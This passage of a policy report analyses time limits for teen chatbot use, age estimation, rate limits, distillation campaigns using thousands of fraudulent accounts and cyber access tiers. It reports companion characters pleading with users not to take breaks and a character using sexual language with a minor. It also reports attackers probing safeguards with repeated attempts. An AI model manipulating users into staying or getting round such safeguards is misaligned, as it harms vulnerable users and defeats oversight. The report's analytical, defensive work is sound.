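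Neither state caps the time users can spend with a companion. A reminder at three hours also comes late, given that Character.AI's average user spent 75 minutes a day on the site. Someone who chats for 40 minutes six times a day would spend four hours with a companion and might never see the mid-session notice. Another weakness in California's wording is that its duties toward minors begin only when the operator knows the user's age, so a company that doesn't know which users are teenagers has fewer duties to them.

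The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services on December 27, 2025. The draft required a pop-up suggesting a pause after two hours of continuous use. It also called for a minors' mode in which guardians could limit time, and it told providers to switch suspected minors into that mode and give them a way to appeal. Five agencies issued the final interim measures in April 2026, and these took effect on July 15. The measures keep the two-hour reminder and bar providers from offering minors virtual relatives or partners.

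More rules may follow in the United States. Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. A federal bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April would let parents decide whether to set time limits.

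### Does more use cause more harm?

All of these limits assume that time spent does harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test, a four-week randomized trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They assigned 981 adults to one of nine conditions, each pairing a way of interacting (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

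People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more, or something else, such as a breakup, may have increased both loneliness and use. The trial supports causal claims about voices and topics, but its evidence on time spent is observational.

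It also provides little evidence about the amounts of use that caps restrict, since average use was just over five minutes a day and Character.AI allowed two hours.

A companion study by Phang, Lampe, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, examined real ChatGPT traffic and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional use was rare overall and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. This favors limits that don't affect most users, but the link between heavy use and poor wellbeing in the study is again a correlation.

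Later in 2025, Kirk and colleagues came closer to a causal answer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Across trials with 3,532 participants, they randomly varied how strongly a model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. Extensive use over a month brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, while signs of attachment grew. But the "dose" in the title is the strength of the model's relationship-seeking, which a provider could lower by changing the model's manner without limiting how long people use it.

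To learn whether a cap helps, researchers would have to randomly assign heavy users to different daily limits and follow them for months. Without such a trial, the argument that a two-hour limit protects teenagers rests on plausibility and evidence from other technologies.

### Lessons from games and phones

China has tried the strictest limits on entertainment. In November 2019 it restricted players under 18 to 1.5 hours of video games a day, and 3 hours on public holidays, with accounts tied to real names. Zendle, Flick, Gordon-Petrovskaya and colleagues (2023) analysed records of more than seven billion hours of play in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. After the rule, an account was 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in a given week as before. The researchers did not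 consider this a meaningful change, because they had decided in advance to disregard anything less than twofold.

The records did not separate minors from adults, so the study cannot prove that time limits fail, although it is often taken as proof. If, for illustration, minors held a fifth of the heavy accounts and the rule halved their heavy play, heavy play overall would drop by a tenth, well inside the range the researchers had agreed to disregard. The researchers can rule out a large effect across all players, which is still awkward for a policy whose supporters promised to end gaming addiction among the young.

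From November 2011, South Korea's "shutdown law" barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, estimated that the law added about a minute and a half to a night's sleep. Mobile games were exempt, so children could easily switch to them. South Korea dropped the law at the start of 2022.

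Limits worked better in trials where participants had agreed to them. Hunt, Marx, Lipson and Young (2018), in *No More FOMO*, asked half of 143 undergraduates to keep Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day for three weeks. Their loneliness and symptoms of depression fell compared with those of students who used the platforms as usual. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave about 2,000 American adults an app for setting their own limits on distracting phone apps. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks.

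In a trial with children, Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024, *JAMA Network Open*) had 89 Danish families with 181 children either carry on as normal or cut leisure screen time to three hours a week per person for two weeks. The children in the restricted families improved moderately on a questionnaire about emotional and behavioral difficulties. Parents filled in the questionnaire and knew which group they were in, so some of the gain may reflect their hopes. The whole household also took part, which is a very different experience from an app locking out one teenager.

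Reminders have the weakest record. TikTok prompts teenagers after 60 minutes, but they can choose to continue. In October 2024 NPR reported that, according to internal documents from a state lawsuit, TikTok had found that the prompts reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The prompts that California and New York require from chatbots arrive later and are just as easy to dismiss.

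Notices suggesting a pause may be even less effective on companion apps. Some of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected described characters that acted upset when the user announced a break. A character that pleads with the user to stay works against the notice, even though the provider controls both.

### Guessing a user's age

Any rule for minors depends on knowing which users are minors. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) calls this the linchpin of the child-safety measures that large platforms are adding. If an age-estimation system mistakes a minor for an adult, the minor gets no protection. An adult mistaken for a minor, known as a false positive, loses functions or has to provide evidence of age to get them back.

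Because most users are adults, even a good age estimator mistakes many adults for minors. Suppose a service has 20 million users, of whom 2 million are minors, and its estimator correctly recognizes 90% of minors and 95% of adults. It would miss 200,000 minors and wrongly flag 900,000 adults, who would make up a third of everyone flagged. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. OpenAI has chosen to risk misclassifying adults rather than miss minors. When its system is unsure, ChatGPT gives the user the under-18 version, which an adult can undo with a selfie or an identity document.

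Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to identify posts by 13- to 17-year-olds from the text alone, relying more on mentions of parents, teachers and exams than on slang. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of the posts it labeled as teenage were labeled correctly, but it missed 26% of the teenage posts. That is a sensible balance for a research sample. A company that used the same method to exclude minors would wrongly block few adults but let about a quarter of the teenagers through.

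Providers can use more evidence than a single post. OpenAI estimates a user's age from the age of the account, the hours when the user is active, patterns of use, conversation topics and the user's stated age. All of these are indirect, and a teenager who gives a false birth date and asks mainly about programming may look much like an adult. Checking documents, as some providers do before they give professionals access to sensitive functions, would be more accurate, but a provider would have to ask every user for them.

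### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features that switch on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. It includes break reminders and a filter for sensitive content that the teenager cannot turn off. Parents who link an account can add Quiet Hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI kept open-ended chat, so its approach is a test of whether a provider can make such chat safer for teenagers without removing it.

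The Youth AI Safety Institute, the research arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran a full set of tests in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on October 7, drew on more than 4,000 prompts and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

Age detection did poorly. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, and none switched to the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. That failure is damaging because the system did not act on an age stated in the conversation. When no age is stated, scripted test accounts may be harder to identify than real teenagers' accounts because they lack months of after-school activity, so the failure rate among real users could be lower.

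The protections also fell short for accounts already in the teen version. ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers considered warranted, and it fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most severe harms. Some results were worse than before the launch. Students could also leave the study periods their parents had set without a parent's help. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay.

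Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and parents received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive history. The system apparently responds to a pattern that builds up over time, which would reduce false alarms about single remarks but would also mean no alert for a teenager whose first conversation is urgent.

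*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on Brinsa's blog about chatbot failures, describes a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. In October, the Center for Countering Digital Harm set up four linked pairs of accounts. The parents in the UK and Ireland received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but those in the United States and Canada received none. The center judged 49 of 120 first answers harmful, and the count rose to 98 after up to 20 minutes of further pressing. The safeguards weakened with repeated questioning, as they do in other long conversations.

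Neither test measures harm to actual teenagers, and both groups campaign for child safety. The institute also takes money from makers of some of the products it evaluates. Still, its before-and-after design is stronger than most outside testing. A company that disputes the results could publish its own figures for missed minors and missed alerts.

### How strict should the limits be?

Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, propose limits for all users. Chatbots would stop a conversation after a set period, restrict the number of interactions per day and erase past chats, so that no emotional continuity develops. They argue that companies design these products to win trust and attachment, and that it is unfair to expect users to resist that design. The October tests add a practical reason for a cap, which works even when the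 system fails to recognize a crisis. ChatGPT failed to recognize one in more than a quarter of the cases where it mattered.

Dignum and colleagues admit that frustrated users may find workarounds or turn to providers with no safeguards, and the most dependent users have the strongest reason to do so. The gaming evidence partly supports this worry, since neither China nor South Korea achieved much by imposing limits on players who had not asked for them.

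Ambrose opposes bans for minors, age checks for all users and laws that regulate time limits. In her view, they repeat the mistakes of social media policy and cut children off from useful tools. She proposes an optional "child flag" that parents would set once on each phone or computer and that apps would have to respect. She also supports time limits when parents choose them. The flag would avoid most of the guesswork of age estimation, but it would not help children whose parents never set it, who may well be those with the least support at home. Koh (2026), however, argues in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that ChatGPT for Teens cannot protect young people reliably unless governments require age checks.

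Teenagers themselves raise a harder objection. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, some users valued companion chatbots for comfort, creative writing and practice at difficult conversations, and one had lost a way of managing their mental health because they were still a minor. These users often accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else. When the ban was announced, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, told Nolan that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on its chatbots.

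Supporters of the ban can answer that dependence is itself the injury, and that every month of delay creates more of it. They can also point out that the targeted alternative has sometimes failed. One user described a character that continued using sexual language after learning the user was underage. Both replies are fair, but they address whether to end access and don't settle how to do it. A longer taper, with advance notice and a referral to human help, would cost a provider little and would meet much of Jain's objection.

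Jain also argued, in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), that the ban changes none of the incentives behind the design and that adults are susceptible too. This criticism applies to any rule based on age. Blake and colleagues mention that Character.AI had new characters email users to draw them back. An age limit stops this for minors but not for a lonely 19-year-old. Daily caps for adults would reach such people, but they would also override the choices of millions who have no problem, so a self-set limit of the kind Allcott and colleagues tested looks like a better first step for adults.

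Events have strengthened the privacy objection more than any other. One user in the Reddit study left a platform that had moved them to a restricted mode and asked for a face check, because they feared being hacked or identified. Companies can avoid face scans by estimating age from behavior, but that requires analyzing what people talk about and when. Then Character.AI went bankrupt, and the assets up for auction included the chats of 2.1 million minors, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data.

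The terms announced on December 2 exclude minors' accounts and data from the sale. The company could exclude them because it had sorted its users by age, so here the age check also protected the privacy of the minors it had identified. Under the same terms, the buyer receives the chats of any teenager who had passed as an adult, along with the rest of the platform.

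## Limits on the number and speed of requests

A person typing into a chatbot can send perhaps a few hundred messages a day, while a program connected to the same model can send thousands a minute. Rate limits mainly control automated use. How well they prevent misuse depends on whether a harm takes many requests or only one.

### How a rate limit works

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers, the company meters access to its Claude models with a standard method called the token bucket. Imagine a bucket that holds at most 10 credits and gains one every second. Each request costs one credit. A program that has been idle can send 10 requests at once, but the provider rejects the eleventh with an error message. Five seconds later, the bucket has credits for five more. In the first minute the program can get at most 10 + 60 = 70 requests through, and in the first hour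 at most 3,610. The size of the bucket determines how large a burst can be, and the refill rate determines the total over a long period. (The "tokens" in the name are these credits, not the pieces of words that language models read.)

Other quotas reset at a fixed time. Google, for example, renews the daily allowance for its Gemini models at midnight Pacific time.

Providers also limit the amount of text, because a single request can contain a whole book. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists separate maximums for requests, text and images, and whichever the customer reaches first applies.

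Companies differ in whose requests they count together. OpenAI and Anthropic set limits for a whole organization, and customers can set lower ones for a project or team within it. Google sets limits by project, so creating more access keys for the same project does not raise the limit. All three companies also set limits by model, and related models may share one.

When a usage limit applies to a whole organization, one abusive person can go unnoticed among thousands of users of the same app. OpenAI therefore advises developers to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds it.

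### Limits for cost and limits for safety

Customers start with a low allowance and move up as they spend money or build a record. The table lists the paid tiers in the three companies' 2026 documentation.

| Provider | Tier | How a customer qualifies | Monthly spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Build | $5 in purchases | $500 |
| OpenAI | Launch | $100 in purchases | $5,000 |
| OpenAI | Grow | $500 in purchases | $200,000 |
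| Anthropic | Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 |
| Anthropic | Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 |
| Anthropic | Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 |
| Google | Tier 1 | Linked billing account | $250 |
| Google | Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days after first payment | $2,000 |
| Google | Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days after first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

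All three companies mention abuse among their reasons for these limits, but most of the details concern cost and capacity. OpenAI's example of abuse is someone flooding the service with requests to disrupt it, which harms the service and its other customers. OpenAI also slows customers whose traffic grows too quickly, even if they are below their maximum. Anthropic's limits on incoming text mostly exclude text the system has recently stored, because processing it again costs little. Anthropic would have no reason to exclude this text if the limits were designed to prevent misuse.

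The clearest safety measure is Anthropic's Evaluation tier, where new organizations may start with lower limits while they build a history. Anthropic describes these limits as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. According to its *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, "there's no deposit or purchase that moves you up". Google's waiting periods may also help prevent fraud, because they give the owner of a stolen credit card time to report it.

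In other cases the purpose of the limit is unclear. Anthropic allows less text per minute for its Fable models than for Opus 5.5, and Google sets tighter limits on preview models. Both policies could reflect caution about a powerful or little-tested model, or a shortage of computing power.

An organization that has bought $5 of credit from OpenAI can send up to 5,000 requests a minute to the company's Astra models. That limit can accommodate a business with many users, but it is far too high to stop one person from trying a forbidden request again and again.

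### Harms that need many requests

Spam and fraud usually require many messages, because most recipients ignore them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 of these characters, who talked with at least 25,000 real people. The deception was not visible in any single exchange, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app.

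A limit on volume could in principle stop a fraud that a safety classifier misses when it checks one exchange at a time. But 2.36 million messages in two weeks averages only about 117 a minute, well below the lowest standard limit in Anthropic's current documentation, which is 1,000 a minute. A low spending limit would have been a much bigger obstacle if the studio had used a single account, but it used a shifting supply of accounts from resellers.

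Copying a model through its answers also requires many requests. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate a stronger model's replies to many prompts. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, explains that the copy's abilities depend partly on the number of replies obtained and partly on the computing power available for training. The copy may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards.

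A copy trained on fewer replies should be weaker, though perhaps not in proportion. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the copiers it caught had collected. A limit that halved the number of exchanges they could collect might weaken their copies only slightly.

### Harms that need one success

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one useful answer. As with rare catastrophes, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with probability p, is

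1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.001. A limit of 50 attempts a day gives a user about a 5% chance of at least one success per day, while a limit of 5,000 gives more than 99%. A user who opens 20 accounts under the stricter limit can make 1,000 attempts a day, which raises the chance to about 63%.

A user with one account can reach 1,000 attempts, and the same 63%, by continuing for 20 days instead of opening extra accounts. A limit per account therefore delays the user, which is useful only if the provider acts in that time, for example by noticing the failed attempts, closing the account or repairing the weakness.

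The provider also has to identify which accounts belong to the same user. If it recognizes that all 20 do and applies a single limit to them, the daily chance falls back to 5%. If it finds and closes only half of them, 500 attempts remain and the chance is still about 39%.

These figures are idealized because real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse every version of a request for the same reason, in which case the figures overstate an attacker's chances. They can also understate them, which is more worrying, because attackers learn from what works. In one case in Anthropic's report, an AI company sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way of making Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the company then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. With a limit of 50 requests a day, one account would have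 needed about eight months to send the test requests.

### Spreading requests over many accounts

Ansari's taxonomy of controls lists users who spread their queries over many accounts as a threat to any control at the point of use. The best-documented examples come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the accounts also got around a regional ban.

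The campaigns grew, and in September Anthropic reported further attempts by seven China-based companies. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to people affiliated with the technology company Alibaba, made over 151 million exchanges between May and July. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

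Divided evenly among its accounts, Alibaba's peak comes to about 860 exchanges per account per day, or fewer than one a minute. Moonshot used its accounts even less heavily, passing almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 accounts over ten days, an average of about six requests per account per day. The limit of 50 a day in the example above would have frustrated many ordinary customers without affecting an account used so lightly.

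Some copying requires no account. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other services. A rate limit cannot restrict the resale of answers Claude has already given.

Anthropic is the only source for these figures and competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in presenting the copying as large and illicit. It says it is highly confident about who ran the campaigns, citing technical records and, in some of the February cases, confirmation from other companies. The number of exchanges is probably more reliable than any conclusion about how much they improved the copiers' models.

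### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's countermeasures focus on links between accounts and the content of replies. In February it described tools for detecting coordinated activity across many accounts, and said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. By September it was trying to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them, so it could act against the whole group instead of banning accounts one at a time. It also asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of unauthorized resale or use from an unsupported country.

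Other measures make each answer less useful to a copier. Claude's written reasoning is especially valuable as training material, so Anthropic now provides a summary of it and has made the original harder to extract. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributed the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning.

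This effect is large, and the evidence is better than for most usage restrictions. But Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, and some copiers may have become better at hiding. The result is also little evidence for rate limits themselves, because the main change was in what a user could learn from each request.

Some of the copying also moved to other models. Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

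### Limits on agents

An agent can turn one user instruction into hundreds of requests to a model, many of which lead to actions such as running code or sending an email. A provider or developer can limit the agent's steps, running time or spending, and can restrict the tools it may use.

Step limits protect against accidents as well as misuse, and the formula for repeated attempts applies here too. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, a task of 50 steps would go wrong about 5% of the time and one of 5,000 steps almost always. Real agents can notice and correct some errors, so the risk may grow more slowly. But agents save people the most work on long tasks, and a low step limit removes much of that benefit.

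Time limits have a similar problem because agents work fast. In one intrusion that Anthropic describes, criminals using Claude went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A one-day limit would not have prevented that, and a one-hour limit would interrupt a lot of legitimate programming. Someone can also restart a stopped agent with a note of what it has already done.

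Spending limits are easier to set, but they don't always take effect immediately. OpenAI offers customers an alert, which lets the agent continue, and a hard limit, which blocks further requests. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that Google's project spending caps have a delay of about ten minutes. It also mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, an agent could spend another $100 before the cap stopped it. Google separately limits spending in any ten-minute period to $10 for some Tier 1 customers and $200 for some in the higher tiers.

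Money is a poor measure of danger, however, because an agent can delete a company's files for a few cents. Limits on tools address the danger more directly. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot erase it, however long it runs. O'Brien and colleagues propose restricting a model's ability to browse the web or use other software, and capping how often it can do so in a given time. They also propose limits on autonomy, which would stop a model from setting itself new goals or restrict it to answering questions rather than carrying out tasks. A company could apply these limits only in high-stakes settings, which would leave most agents useful.

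Providers' published limits are much cruder. For its service that runs agents on customers' behalf, Anthropic lets each organization make up to 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and similar items. An organization can therefore start up to 18,000 sessions an hour, and the limit does not restrict what an agent does once it has started.

### Who bears the burden

A uniform limit per account restricts an honest heavy user more than an attacker, because the honest user normally has one account and the attacker has thousands. In October 2026, users on OpenAI's community forum asked for ways around the five-hour and weekly limits on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One proposed relaxing the five-hour limit when demand was low. That would be reasonable if the limit were meant to protect capacity, but a limit meant to prevent misuse would have to apply at all times. The threads had few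 readers and do not show how many people the limits inconvenience.

A small new company that suddenly succeeds may look much like a fraudulent account, because it has real customers to serve but no history with the provider. Anthropic raises its starting limits automatically as an organization builds up usage, and customers can request more once they use at least half of their allowance. The company also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because fraudsters had used these routes most often. However, these groups have little money or staff to spare for extra checks.

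Rate limits especially affect safety researchers, because testing a safeguard takes many attempts to defeat it. In their study of long conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated well over 100,000 replies for each model and request. At 50 replies a day, one such test would take more than five years. They used open-weight models, which have no rate limits, but nobody can test a closed commercial model that way. A limit on refused requests alone would spare most customers but still stop these researchers, so a provider that set one would need to exempt them.

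O'Brien and colleagues propose another kind of exception, for customers whose work protects other people. In their scenario where a provider restores an hourly limit, the list of exempt customers includes emergency services and energy companies. The provider contacts safety-critical customers missing from the list to discuss switching to other systems, and lifts the limit several months later. Preparing the list in advance matters because the provider would have little time during an incident to decide who needs an exemption.

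Exempt accounts are also attractive to thieves. In another of the paper's scenarios, the company grants no exemptions because attackers might break into those accounts. Anthropic describes a real case in which an attacker stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A provider could reduce this danger by limiting each exemption to the customer's normal work, so that an energy company's account would lose its exemption if it began probing other companies' networks.

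## Access tiers and identity checks

Access tiers are an attempt to tell honest customers from criminals, which rate limits don't do. OpenAI and Anthropic have built detailed tiers for cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same help as attackers.

### Why the request alone is not enough

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the company's approach with the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in a program, meaning flaws that an attacker could use to break in. The program's owner might ask in order to repair the flaws, and a thief might use the same words in order to exploit them. A safety classifier that sees only the text has to allow both requests or block both. Asking users to state their purpose doesn't solve the problem, because a thief can lie.

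A provider can screen requests better if it knows something about who is asking. Suppose, in an invented example, that 10,000 people ask for the same attack code and 100 of them are criminals. An identity check might drive away 90 of the criminals and, because it is a nuisance, a fifth of the 9,900 honest users. That would leave 10 criminals among 7,930 people, so the share of harmful requests would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. But 1,980 honest users would lose access to the function. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the real proportions in its descriptions of its program.

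OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how replies differ between levels of access. OpenAI asked for code demonstrating a published vulnerability in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The default version of GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the demonstration. OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live website, which GPT-5.5 declined even for the verified defender. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the attack and tried it on a test server. OpenAI reserved that model for specialized work such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

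OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more skilled. An identity check for a model like this is only as useful as the safeguards on the ordinary model, because anyone who could jailbreak the ordinary model would get similar skills without showing identification.

### One user's path through the tiers

An independent researcher who uses Codex to look for flaws in open-source software starts at the default level, where OpenAI has trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and uses classifiers to detect suspicious activity. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, in April 2026 a flagged request went to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills. The researcher would have seen a notice and received slower, poorer answers. After repeated flags, OpenAI could redirect all her requests until she resolved the matter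 through the trusted access program or the measure expired.

To join as an individual today, an applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and own a hardware security key, a small device that proves at sign-in that its holder is present. Nobody can copy the secret stored inside it, so a thief who tricks the applicant into revealing a password still can't log in. OpenAI gave existing individual members until October 1, 2026 to meet this requirement. Applicants then go through an identity check. Willison (2026) reported in April that users submitted a photo of a government ID to Persona, a service that Character.AI also used. Under its current rules, OpenAI also considers the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

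Approval takes effect only when an approved user turns on Daybreak, OpenAI's name now for its cybersecurity program, for a particular request. The model then refuses less often, but OpenAI may still block, slow or redirect a request that looks ambiguous or looks like offensive cyber activity.

Monitoring continues after approval, and it is harder if the provider keeps no records. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests or the replies. OpenAI does not include this arrangement in Daybreak approval. An organization that has it and wants GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model, must first set up a system called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires members to let the company retain data, unless their organization is already exempt for its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic plans to let eligible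 organizations store the data in cloud systems they control. That would ease a worry for security teams, whose conversations with a model may describe unfixed flaws in their own systems.

The researcher can lose her access without misusing it. If she turns off the required account security or no longer has a qualifying key, OpenAI can revoke its approval. She then has to repeat the identity check and may not regain access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

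### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, because of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and an invitation-only program offered researchers and teams more permissive models.

In April OpenAI announced it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) added further tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top. That model could analyze compiled software without its source code, which helps defenders examine suspicious files. OpenAI warned that customers with zero data retention might not get the more permissive models, especially if they used another company's platform, where OpenAI sees less of who is using the model and why.

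GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May for defenders of critical infrastructure, and in June ITPro reported plans for a fuller version, still in limited release. By September OpenAI was running two tiers, Daybreak Blue for common defensive work and Daybreak Red for more sensitive work such as penetration testing.

The effect of each tier now also depends on the model. GPT-6 Sol and several older models refuse fewer requests from users with Blue, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organization has Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red and accepts requests only from internet addresses that the organization has registered. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so verified independent researchers still face the standard safeguards on Astra.

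### Glasswing and Anthropic's tiers

In early April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but, under Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 partners that build or maintain essential software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join, each of which had to meet security requirements.

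Professionals blocked by the classifiers on Anthropic's public models could apply separately to its Cyber Verification Program. An early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations with zero data retention. In October the company replaced the program's single level with three and placed existing Glasswing members in the top one. The two companies' systems now look much alike.

| Provider | Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Conditions |
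|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities and repairs | Hardware key for individuals |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized attacks on systems, controlled vulnerability research | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic | Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Similar to Daybreak Blue | Identity or business check, no default limit on users |
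| Anthropic | Red Team Access | Organizations | Penetration testing, writing attack code | Up to 75 users, background checks |
| Anthropic | Specialized Access | Organizations | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 users, review with the US government |

Anthropic asks for more evidence for broader permissions. A company applying for Red Team Access for its own staff must document its security program, name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It must also show that the team is competent, for example through professional certificates or published research. Drug safety programs similarly rely on certified prescribers.

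Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. Anthropic (2026) told a member by email in September that it still blocks ransomware development regardless of a user's status.

Anthropic's program adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards, and those for research biology stay on in every tier. A university with both a security team and a virology laboratory could get wider permission only for the security team. Anthropic does not give a reason, but the two fields differ in how much harm one mistake can do. A company can usually patch a flaw once an attack reveals it, but nobody can recall the design of a dangerous pathogen. If a provider opened a biology tier, an error rate that is tolerable among security researchers could be far too high.

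### What the providers report

In September OpenAI counted "thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces" (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Anthropic has given approximate numbers for Glasswing, but its guides to the verification program do not include the number of people who applied or were accepted.

The most detailed results concern Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

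Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as serious. By late May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers, and 75 of those had been patched.

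Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds the data suspicious and objects that Anthropic is asking the public to trust results it won't release in detail. He also denies that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. If he is right, withholding it from the public protected very little. Anthropic's explanation for the missing details is sound for unrepaired flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. The company attributes the low number of patches to the early date, to repairs made without public notice and to overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

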